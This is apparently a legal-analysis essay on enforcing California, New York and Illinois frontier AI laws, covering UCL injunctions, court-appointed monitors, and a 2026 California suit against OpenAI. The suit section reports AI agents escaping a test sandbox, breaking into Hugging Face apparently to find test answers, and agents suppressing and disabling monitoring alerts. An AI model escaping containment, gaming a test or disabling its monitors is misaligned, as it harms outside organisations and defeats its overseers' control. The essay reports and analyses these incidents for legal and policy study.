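Of the four texts, only SB 1047 combined a mandatory audit with an express power for the attorney general to seek injunctions.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, in force) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
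| **Main civil penalty** | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%; only with harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the DFS office for registration and fees | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for registration and fees |
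| **Express injunction** | Yes, for any violation | Only in whistleblower cases | No | No |
| **Oversight body** | Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved rules from the Government Operations Agency | No new body; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | DIGIT, a new office within DFS | No new body; the emergency management agency registers developers and receives reports |

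## Injunctions and monitors a California court could order

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it doesn't expressly let a court order the developer to stop. A court might be able to do that under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general business statute decades older than the AI laws. The UCL allows a court to issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can punish it for contempt.

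The argument that a broken safety framework could lead to a court-ordered monitor has four steps:

1. A violation of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under the UCL.
2. A court may issue the orders needed to prevent such a practice, and may even appoint a receiver.
3. These remedies are available on top of those in other laws, unless another law expressly provides otherwise.
4. A court that issues an injunction may appoint someone to supervise compliance with it.

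No appellate court has decided whether the argument works for SB 53, though California's pending suit against OpenAI could raise parts of it.

### How the UCL borrows other laws

The UCL prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice. Under the "unlawful" category, a plaintiff can base a UCL claim on a violation of almost any other law. In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc* (Werdegar, 1998), a for-profit company suing on the public's behalf accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors. Only public lawyers could enforce the criminal ban on such sales. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit anyway, because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL and used the criminal ban only to show that the sales were unlawful.

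The court took the same approach to a federal banking law in *Rose v. Bank of America* (Corrigan, 2013). Congress had repealed the section that let customers sue for damages, but the customers could still use the UCL to seek restitution and an injunction. The court explained that to block a UCL claim, another provision must "actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct."

SB 53 fits this pattern. It requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, and releasing a model is a business act. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove repeated violations, so one untested release could be enough. Some older cases had required more than a single transaction, but as Werdegar recounted, the legislature overruled them in 1992 by adding the word "act" to the UCL's definition.

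The state would still have to prove that the developer violated SB 53. If a judge accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, a UCL claim based on the same alleged breach would fail too.

A false claim of compliance is easier to challenge, because it may be a fraudulent business practice regardless of SB 53. It might also violate the state's false advertising law if the company made it to promote its products. Section 17535 of California's Business and Professions Code gives courts the same power to issue injunctions and appoint receivers in false advertising cases.

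#### Local prosecutors and private plaintiffs

The UCL also allows more people to sue. District attorneys can bring UCL cases, and so can the city attorneys of the largest cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Private plaintiffs can sue too, but a 2004 ballot measure requires them to have lost money or property because of the violation, which few people could show if a developer skipped a safety test.

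SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for "a civil penalty described in this section." A developer would cite that restriction against a local prosecutor's UCL suit, but it covers only the penalty, and the prosecutor would be seeking UCL remedies instead. The tobacco ban in *Stop Youth Addiction* also limited who could enforce it directly, and this didn't stop the UCL suit.

The developer could also cite a clause in SB 53 that overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later about catastrophic risk from frontier developers. That argument looks weak because a city attorney who sues under the UCL is applying state law, and the court in *Stop Youth Addiction* rejected a similar argument based on a clause about local tobacco ordinances.

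### What a court may order

A court may issue injunctions under California's *Business and Professions Code Section 17203* (2023) and make the orders "necessary to prevent" unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver." It may also order a company to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition.

In *Kraus v. Trinity Management Services, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court described two broad categories of remedy, one to prevent future violations and one to restore the proceeds of past ones. Neither is meant to punish, so an attorney general who wants a monitor would have to show that it would help prevent another violation, however badly the company had behaved.

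The UCL also has its own civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which only public prosecutors can seek. This is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be large if a court counts each customer who received a false statement as a separate violation.

Section 17202 of the UCL allows courts to grant preventive relief, such as an injunction, "to enforce a penalty, forfeiture, or penal law" in a case of unfair competition. This is an exception to California's Civil Code, which generally forbids preventive orders to enforce a penalty or a criminal law. Without the exception, a developer could argue that the Civil Code bars an injunction because SB 53's framework duty is enforceable only by a penalty.

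Section 17203 mentions receivers but not monitors. The state would argue that a court can appoint a monitor anyway, because a receiver is usually much more intrusive. Receivers commonly take control of property or money, while a monitor watches and reports. The word "including" also suggests that receivership is one example of what a court can order. This is a good argument, but the order must still be necessary, and a judge who could appoint a receiver in an extreme case might see no need for a monitor in an ordinary one.

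### Whether SB 53's penalty is the only remedy

The developer's best legal defense is that the legislature created a new duty in SB 53, chose a penalty for breaking it, and meant that penalty to be the only remedy. California courts generally treat a statutory remedy as exclusive if the statute creates a right that didn't exist at common law and provides a comprehensive and detailed scheme for enforcing it (*Rojo v. Kliger*, Panelli, 1990).

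The first half of the rule helps the developer. Before SB 53, AI companies had no general legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature also considered how to enforce the new duty and capped the penalty. The developer could argue that the UCL would make the cap almost meaningless, because an injunction with a monitor could cost much more than $1 million and last for years.

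The second half is harder for the developer. In *Rojo*, two assistants sued a doctor for sexual harassment, and he argued that California's employment discrimination statute was their only remedy. The statute had one agency to investigate complaints and another to decide cases, but the court found it not comprehensive enough to displace other remedies, partly because it generally didn't apply to employers with fewer than five workers.

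SB 53's penalty clause is two short paragraphs and includes no agency process for deciding whether a developer complied. It also doesn't cover smaller frontier developers. If it were the only way to enforce SB 53's safety duties, the attorney general couldn't enforce them against those companies, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

#### SB 53's clause on other laws

The *Rojo* court's more basic reason was that the discrimination statute expressly disclaimed any intent to repeal other state laws on the subject. The court therefore did not need a general rule about exclusive remedies.

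SB 53 has a comparable clause in section 5(c), which is uncodified but still law. It provides that SB 53's duties and obligations are cumulative with those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." The UCL was existing law when Newsom signed SB 53, and it allowed injunctions.

The developer could still argue that section 5(c) protects remedies for conduct that was already illegal, such as fraud, but doesn't add a remedy for breaking a safety framework. *Rojo* leaves some room for this reading because the claims it preserved, such as assault, didn't depend on the discrimination statute, whereas the state would be using SB 53 itself to show that the developer acted unlawfully.

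A developer could also argue that the legislature chose stronger wording for SB 53's whistleblower remedies than for the rest of the act. The whistleblower section makes its remedies cumulative to those "available under all other laws of this state," which is almost exactly the UCL's wording. Section 5(c) is less direct, since it refers to the act's duties and obligations, not its penalty.

#### Why the state would probably win this point

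The state has a good answer in the UCL. The California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 17205* (2023) makes UCL remedies cumulative to those in all other California laws "unless otherwise expressly provided." Even if section 5(c) preserved nothing, the developer would have to find an express exclusion of the UCL in SB 53, and there isn't one.

The legislature has written such exclusions into other laws. Werdegar gave several examples, including a law on pricing items in shops that expressly makes its own remedies the only ones available to both private parties and public officials. Another law bars prosecutors from bringing separate actions over the same conduct under the UCL and a criminal statute on repeated fraud.

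The court in *Stop Youth Addiction* left open whether the legislature could ever limit the UCL by implication. A developer would have to show that the UCL and California's frontier AI law are irreconcilable, and they don't seem to be, since a court can both fine a company for missing a test and order it to run future tests.

The developer's strongest precedent is probably the California Supreme Court's *Loeffler v. Target Corporation* (2014), in which customers used consumer protection laws to dispute sales tax that a store had collected. The court rejected their suit because it was inconsistent with the tax code's refund procedure, which was the only way to resolve such disputes. But a UCL suit over a safety framework wouldn't bypass any procedure in SB 53, because the attorney general has to go to court under either law.

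Finally, the developer might cite legislative history, since SB 1047 expressly authorized injunctions and SB 53 doesn't. *Rose* gives the state a partial answer. The bank there cited a failed attempt in Congress to restore customers' right to sue for damages, but the court gave it little weight because it didn't address state-law claims. The comparison is imperfect because the California legislature considered both AI bills and also controls the UCL. Still, leaving injunctions out of SB 53 doesn't by itself remove a court's existing power to order them under the UCL.

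The state has the better argument that SB 53 leaves UCL injunctions available. I expect most of the difficulty to come when a judge has to decide what the order should contain.

### The limits on an injunction

#### Is another violation likely?

An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, so the state generally has to show that the company will probably break the law again. The 1992 amendments let courts issue injunctions against a company that "has engaged" in unfair competition, even if it has stopped, but the order must still be necessary to prevent future violations.

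A company that missed one test, admitted it and quickly completed the test could plausibly argue that no order is necessary. That argument would be weaker if the company had missed several tests or hidden that it missed any. If it insisted during the lawsuit that it had never had to run the tests, a judge could reasonably infer that it would skip them again.

#### Does the order fit the violation?

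An order should address the violation the state proved. If a developer skipped outside testing, a judge could require the testing and proof that it took place. The judge would have much less reason to appoint someone to review the company's cybersecurity, hiring or next training run.

SB 53's findings give some support to both sides of a dispute over what a monitor may review. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency," and added that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. A developer could argue that a monitor who judges whether its models are safe goes well beyond transparency. The state could answer that a monitor who checks only whether the company followed what it published serves transparency directly, so a monitor limited to compliance has a much better chance of surviving an appeal.

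#### Is the order clear enough?

A judge can punish a company for violating an injunction, so the injunction must state clearly what the company has to do. An order to "follow the safety framework" would be unclear wherever the framework is unclear. Such an order would not have resolved the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework required. The judge would first have to decide what the framework requires and then write that into the order.

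Appointing a monitor does not make a vague order clear. If the company's framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and the judge repeats those words in the order, the monitor would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. That would give a private person considerable power over the company without a clear legal standard. A safer order would require specific steps, such as giving a named tester access to the model for a minimum number of days.

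#### Can the developer remove the promise?

A developer's freedom to change its framework creates another problem. If a court ordered a company to carry out the outside tests that its framework promises, the company could remove the promise, release its next model without the tests, and arguably still comply with the order.

The court could try to prevent this by ordering the developer to keep the promise unchanged for a few years. The developer would object that SB 53 lets it choose its own commitments, so the court would be requiring more than the law does. The state could reply that an injunction may restrict otherwise lawful conduct when necessary to stop a developer from repeating a violation. Both positions are reasonable. A judge might prefer a narrower order that lets the developer weaken its testing promises but requires it to announce the change publicly before it releases a model.

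### Public nuisance as a second route

The state could also sue for public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on SB 53. Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health, or that obstructs the free use of property and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Section 3494 lets an authorized public body or officer abate a public nuisance, meaning remove or correct it.

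The leading modern example is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a California Court of Appeal case in which ten cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint inside homes. The evidence showed that the companies or their predecessors promoted the paint for decades even though they knew lead dust was poisonous. The trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make the homes safer.

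The appeals court upheld much of the decision but limited the fund to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not show that the companies had caused the problem in later homes. *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), as summarized by Justia, also matters for AI because it held that a court can find a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation declares the thing unlawful. In February 2018, Tom Neltner, chemicals policy director at the Environmental Defense Fund, noted that the California Supreme Court had declined to hear the companies' appeal.

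A nuisance claim would largely avoid the argument about exclusive remedies. Under *Rojo*, when a statute adds a remedy for a right that already existed at common law, the older remedy usually remains available. The state also wouldn't have to interpret the developer's safety framework.

But the state would need to show an actual nuisance. A model that had broken into many companies' computers could plausibly qualify, as could one that was helping large numbers of people commit crimes. A missed safety test is much further from the lead paint case, because the paint companies knew their product was poisonous, while a developer that skips a test may not know whether its model is dangerous. The state would have a better case if the developer had promoted the model after its own tests found a serious danger.

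Abating the nuisance could be easier with AI than with lead paint, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model without entering anyone's home. If the developer has released the model weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. A court might then have to consider a remedy closer to the lead paint fund, such as money to repair damaged computer systems.

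Courts in other states don't always accept such claims; Rhode Island's highest court, for example, rejected a similar lead paint case in 2008. A California developer would argue that *ConAgra* should not extend from paint to software.

### Appointing a monitor

After judgment, section 564 of the California Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint someone else, called a receiver, "to carry the judgment into effect." An appeals court will usually overturn the appointment only if the judge abused their discretion.

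*ConAgra* shows that a court can do this without a defendant's consent, since the lead paint companies fought the case through trial and appeal. The trial court wanted a receiver to pay grants from the fund to cities and counties that applied. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the fund needed a receiver, whose costs would come out of the fund.

However, the appeals court found that the record didn't support the trial court's choice of receiver, a state office for preventing childhood lead poisoning. The companies had argued that the office wasn't impartial and that it had never agreed to serve. The court sent the case back for a hearing on who would be a suitable receiver.

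A court could have serious difficulty finding a receiver in an AI case, because few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence that a judge would want. California generally bars the parties, their lawyers and others with an interest in a case from serving as receiver unless the parties consent in writing. The Midas Project would likely draw an objection because it has accused OpenAI of violations. The state could object to an organization that already tests a company's models under contract.

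*ConAgra* is also only a partial precedent. Its receiver would have handled money, while an AI monitor would read confidential documents and question employees. The same legal principle of carrying out a judgment may apply to both, but an AI company would have much more to object to.

#### Sutter Health

The best California example of a monitor comes from a settlement with Sutter Health, the largest hospital system in Northern California. A health benefits trust sued Sutter in 2014, and the state followed in 2018, accusing it of contracting practices that raised prices. The parties settled in October 2019, one day before the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Final Approval of $575 Million Settlement* (2021).

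The complaints relied on California's antitrust law, the UCL or both. Under the California Attorney General's proposed *Final Judgment and Order Pursuant to Stipulation*, the court entered judgment "without trial and upon consent of the parties." Sutter Health called the settlement voluntary.

Sutter agreed to pay $575 million, stop certain contracting practices and cooperate with a court-approved monitor for at least 10 years. The monitor can investigate complaints and present evidence to the court. The duties listed in the California Attorney General's call for applications included compelling Sutter to disclose documents confidentially and interviewing witnesses. The monitor could also bring in consultants.

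These are roughly the powers that a monitor of an AI developer would need. The monitor could use documents to find out whether the company had ordered a test, and interviews to find out why if it hadn't. The power to give evidence to the judge is especially useful because the monitor could report a problem without the attorney general's help. Ten years would be a very long time to monitor an AI company, though, since its models and safety methods may change completely within two.

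Judge Anne-Christine Massullo rejected the first proposed settlement in the Sutter antitrust case over the selection of the monitor. The parties had jointly chosen Jesse Caplan of Affiliated Monitors, according to The Source's *Court Officially Rejects Sutter’s Proposed Settlement Due to Inadequate Compliance Monitor Selection*. KFF Health News' *After 18 Months, Sutter Antitrust Settlement Finally Poised for Formal Approval* reported that Massullo thought their selection process had not properly considered the court's emphasis on diversity, equity and inclusion.

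The parties then proposed Dionne Lomax, from the same firm, as monitor, and Massullo gave the settlement final approval in August 2021, according to The Source's *Court Approval of Final Settlement Concludes State Antitrust Action Against Sutter Health*. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement*, Massullo explained that she could approve or reject the agreement but not rewrite it. A judge who imposed a monitor after a trial would have more freedom to write the terms, but would have to justify each one on the evidence.

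#### Riot Games

In December 2021, the video game developer Riot Games agreed to pay $100 million to settle sex discrimination claims by California's civil rights agency and a group of employees. The settlement included three years of independent monitoring of harassment and retaliation complaints at the company's California offices.

The legal basis was employment discrimination and equal pay law, not the UCL. The case is still a useful comparison because the monitor had a narrow subject and a fixed term. A monitor who checked only a developer's outside testing could have a similarly limited job.

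Both companies consented, so these settlements show that a California court will approve a private monitor with substantial access to a company, but not that a judge could impose one under section 17203 on a company that refuses. To argue that a judge could, the state would have to combine the wording of section 17203, the power to appoint receivers and the example of *ConAgra*. I think a court could accept that argument if the company had given it a strong reason not to trust ordinary reports.

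### The hypothetical developer in a California court

Suppose the hypothetical developer made its two untested releases in 2026 and then falsely claimed to have complied with its framework.

The attorney general could seek SB 53 penalties for the missed tests and the false claim, and could add a claim for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL claim would probably survive an early motion to dismiss because the state doesn't have to prove harm to anyone and the violations are specific enough for a judge to understand. A public nuisance claim would probably fail because a missed test alone doesn't injure the public.

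If the state proved its case, a judge could reasonably order the developer to:

- correct its false statement within 10 days
- get a signed letter from the outside tester before each release for which its framework promises testing, confirming that the tests took place
- send that letter to the attorney general before the release
- announce before a release if it has removed or weakened a promise of outside testing

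The order might last three years. It is clear, addresses what the company did wrong, and lets the company choose its tester. The judge might also order refunds if business customers could show that they bought access to the models because of the false claim.

The developer would use the same order to argue against a monitor. It would say that the tester's letter already comes from an outsider, so there is no reason to pay another one to check that the letter exists. That objection is strong, and the state would need evidence that letters weren't enough, for example that executives had knowingly approved the false claim, altered records or given the tester an older model than the one they released. A monitor could compare the tested model with the released one, which the attorney general couldn't do from a letter.

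The table gives rough estimates for this case and some variations. The estimates assume that the state proves the facts and the court accepts the UCL claim.

| Facts | Injunction | Monitor without the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misses one test, admits it and completes the test late | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| It misses two tests and falsely claims compliance | Likely | Possible but unlikely |
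| Executives also knew the claim was false and hid the records | Very likely | Realistic, if limited to testing |
| The developer disobeys an earlier injunction about testing | Already in place; the judge could strengthen it | Likely |
| It misses two tests, then removes the promise from its framework | Probably limited to truthful statements and advance notice of changes | Unlikely |

Even in the second row's case, the company might agree to a two-year monitor who looks only at outside testing. A trial would expose its internal messages about safety, and a finding that it had lied could help other plaintiffs and worry its customers. The attorney general would also have reason to settle, to avoid an appeal over whether SB 53 allows a UCL injunction at all.

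## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over cyberattacks by AI agents that the company was testing. The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's board.

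*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 31-page complaint with two claims, one under each of those laws. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief," the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff doesn't know firsthand. It has not yet had to prove any of them.

### What the state alleges

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and that roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions.

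OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts the company's explanation. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it was measuring how well they could hack. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

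OpenAI and the California Attorney General disagree about whether the company should have anticipated the July attack. The Attorney General alleges that agents had already escaped in the preceding weeks and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. According to EconoTimes' account of the complaint, in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for several days in May. OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

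Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The state's press release refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents," but Rijo points out that the complaint's figure is for losses of control, only some of which the complaint describes as attacks on outsiders. The larger number is therefore weaker evidence of harm to the public than it first appears.

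In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure environments and constant oversight for these tests but didn't provide them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one allegation is that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

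OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

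### The investigation and the subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta's office had already opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack when it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

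California alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply." According to the state's description, quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the company handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can meet with investigators regularly and still give them few internal documents.

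Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. His office could have asked a court only to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal records and question employees under oath about the state's claims. The judge can also order changes at OpenAI.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint has no separate claim under SB 53. When Bonta's office sues under a specific statute as well as the UCL, it may list both in the caption, as it did in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the Gatalog Foundation, which cites two sections of the Civil Code. The OpenAI caption cites no AI statute, and the summaries by Boone, Johnson and Headwaters Wire don't mention an SB 53 violation.

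SB 53 could still be a basis for the UCL claim, because a plaintiff can borrow another law without naming it in the caption. The monitoring allegation would fit that theory well, since SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework. The state could also ask to add an SB 53 claim later, after seeing more of OpenAI's records.

California explains its use of older laws by saying that OpenAI's technology may be new but the state's laws against harming and deceiving the public are not (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). The older laws also have practical advantages.

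#### Remedies

If a developer violates its own safety framework, the only remedy SB 53 expressly gives the attorney general is a civil penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models, and California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law both allow such orders.

#### Duties during internal testing

Few of SB 53's requirements apply to an attack like this one. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, but some of the models in the July attack were unreleased. A safety framework must address the internal use of models, but only to the extent that this use creates catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face falls far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, although the state could argue that it revealed weaknesses that might lead to something much worse.

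KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was killed or injured and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, OpenAI might have had to report the attack even without an injury. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception.

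A later disclosure may fit SB 53 better. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in early October, that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That happened in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for tests.

#### Proof

To prove deception under the UCL, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the statements and lost money. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower and has a good-faith exception.

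The state can also argue that the testing itself was unfair. It then wouldn't have to prove exactly what OpenAI's framework required, which was the main difficulty in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But "unfair" is a vague standard, and judges often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a developer can't find out how dangerous a model is at hacking if its filters block every attempt. The state's better argument is that OpenAI could have run the same test on machines with no path to the internet.

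Public nuisance is harder to prove than a broken promise. But OpenAI ran these agents itself, so the link between the company and the harm is more direct than in the lead paint case, where other people put the defendants' product on their walls.

### How the penalties depend on counting

The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each UCL violation. One SB 53 violation could cost up to $1 million, the same as the maximum for 400 UCL violations by a single defendant. The table's numbers come from the state's allegations, except for the last row, which is invented.

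| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Incidents OpenAI publicly reported | 27 | $67,500 | $135,000 |
| Admitted losses of control, taken as 80 | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Actions the agents took in that attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
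| One million customers who saw a misleading safety statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Counting each agent or action as a violation would be odd, because the UCL penalizes what a business does. OpenAI would say it made one decision to run one test, however many steps its software took. Counting each badly contained test is more natural, but the resulting penalties would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead found 80 separate violations of OpenAI's safety framework, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $80 million. That comparison favors SB 53, because an agent can escape without the company breaking any promise in its framework.

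Large UCL penalties are realistic only for the deception claim. In a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. But the state would have to show how many of them OpenAI's safety statements reached, and most have probably never read a system card. The judge can also set the penalty well below the maximum.

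Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A court would struggle to calculate those profits because nobody was paying for the models being tested, though OpenAI may have used the test results to build products it later sold.

### What abatement could mean

The Hugging Face attack ended in July, so a court can no longer abate the attack itself. The state would have to persuade the judge that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing way of testing dangerous models, not just the attacks that resulted from it. If it succeeded, the judge might order OpenAI to:

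- run hacking tests only on machines that cannot reach the internet
- monitor every test while it is running, with staff ready to stop it
- notify every organization whose systems its agents entered
- pay those organizations to find and repair the damage

The first order is clear enough for a judge to enforce, but the second would need more detail, such as how quickly staff must respond to an alert. The payments would resemble the fund in the lead paint case but would be much smaller unless the state finds many more victims.

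The summaries of the requested relief in EconoTimes and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* by Smalley (2026) don't mention a monitor, an audit or an outside assessor. A judge could still appoint a monitor. The state seeks "other equitable relief" in the caption, and in a contested California case a judge may grant any relief that fits the facts pleaded and the issues tried, even if the plaintiff didn't request it by name. The state would have to explain why the order needs a monitor.

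The state has a better explanation here than it would for the hypothetical developer that skipped its outside tests, because a letter from the tester could show whether that developer obeyed. OpenAI allegedly didn't notice what its own agents were doing until the victim called. If its monitoring could miss an attack by 700 agents, a signed statement from OpenAI that no more had escaped would be weak evidence. The disagreement over the subpoenas also helps the state, because it suggests that ordinary document requests may not reveal how many incidents there have been.

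OpenAI could reply that it has already given outsiders access through its embedded assessments, which it announced on the day Bonta sued. The state would answer that these assessments are voluntary and limited by contract. A judge might see the program as a good reason to delay appointing a monitor, particularly if the assessors were candid in their first reports about what they had been unable to see.

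### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI's public statements suggest it will argue that it has fixed the problem. That argument would matter most for the injunction and abatement, and much less for penalties. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring weakens the argument, since it came well after OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. But a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them, so OpenAI can fairly say that a court shouldn't treat disclosure as proof of carelessness.

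The objection that Bonta has singled out OpenAI has some factual support. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Still, a company generally can't defend itself by showing that its competitors broke the same law. The competitors' practices are more useful as evidence of what precautions were reasonable, if OpenAI can show that its test environment was no worse than theirs.

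On foreseeability, OpenAI would stress that its agents used a flaw nobody knew about. The state would point to the escapes in May and June. It might also call as a witness Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who told KQED that the job had focused partly on what would happen when models could hack through the infrastructure around them.

The nuisance claim also faces the objection that a break-in at one company harms that company, not the public. The state alleges that agents also entered code databases, public information sites and foreign government health records, and that anything connected to the internet could be next. The intrusions it alleges are much better evidence than the prediction. A judge could accept that agents damaged several organizations and still doubt that this interfered with a right shared by the whole community.

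OpenAI could also argue that the legislature has already decided how to regulate frontier AI, and that a judge shouldn't use nuisance law to write testing rules that SB 53 leaves out. This is a reasonable argument about the judge's discretion but probably not a complete defense. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. California protects conduct from nuisance claims only when a statute expressly authorizes it, and SB 53 doesn't authorize careless model testing. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED points out, but that doesn't make the attack lawful.

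Rijo notes that the complaint doesn't separate the two defendants' conduct, so the Foundation could raise a separate defense that it never ran a test. The state would reply that the Foundation is responsible for overseeing the company's safety and security practices. If the Foundation won, the maximum UCL penalty would fall by half.

The deception claim seems the most likely to succeed, but much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A promise of constant oversight is easier to compare with what happened in July than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. OpenAI may also raise federal and constitutional defenses.

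### Where the case stands

A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days to respond after being served with a complaint. Even if the state served OpenAI on the day it sued, the response would not be due until December 16, 2026. OpenAI may begin with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal violation. The nuisance claim is the more obvious target, and a ruling on it could be the first indication of whether California's nuisance law applies to AI testing.

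If the case survives, a judge rather than a jury would decide the UCL claim and any abatement order. A trial on the full claims could be years away, but the state could ask for a preliminary injunction sooner, for example to keep OpenAI from running hacking tests on connected machines.

The nonprofits' suit could affect the timetable, because the court may assign both cases to the same judge. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property because of the alleged violations, so they could lose early for a reason that has no bearing on the state's case.

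The parties could also settle, as Sutter Health and the state did the day before their trial. OpenAI has already accepted outside assessors on its own terms, so the negotiations might focus on who chooses them, what they can see and whether they report to the judge.

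## New York's Executive Law 63(12) and court-appointed monitors

In November 2022, about six weeks after the state sued, a New York judge ordered an independent monitor for Donald Trump's company over its objection. Sutter Health and Riot Games had agreed to their monitors in California, so the Trump case is better evidence of what a court can impose without a company's consent.

Executive Law 63(12), a 1956 statute, lets New York's attorney general go to court over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The state sued Donald Trump under it in *People of the State of New York v. Donald J. Trump*. In August 2025 the Appellate Division upheld the court-appointed monitor, though the judges disagreed sharply about the case, and the state's highest court is now considering it. The attorney general could try to use the same statute against an AI developer that keeps breaking its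 own safety framework.

### What the attorney general has to prove

Executive Law 63(12) applies to anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or shows "persistent fraud or illegality" in carrying on business. Justice Arthur Engoron quoted the statute in full in *People v Trump* (Engoron, 2022), the order granting the monitor.

#### Repeated or persistent

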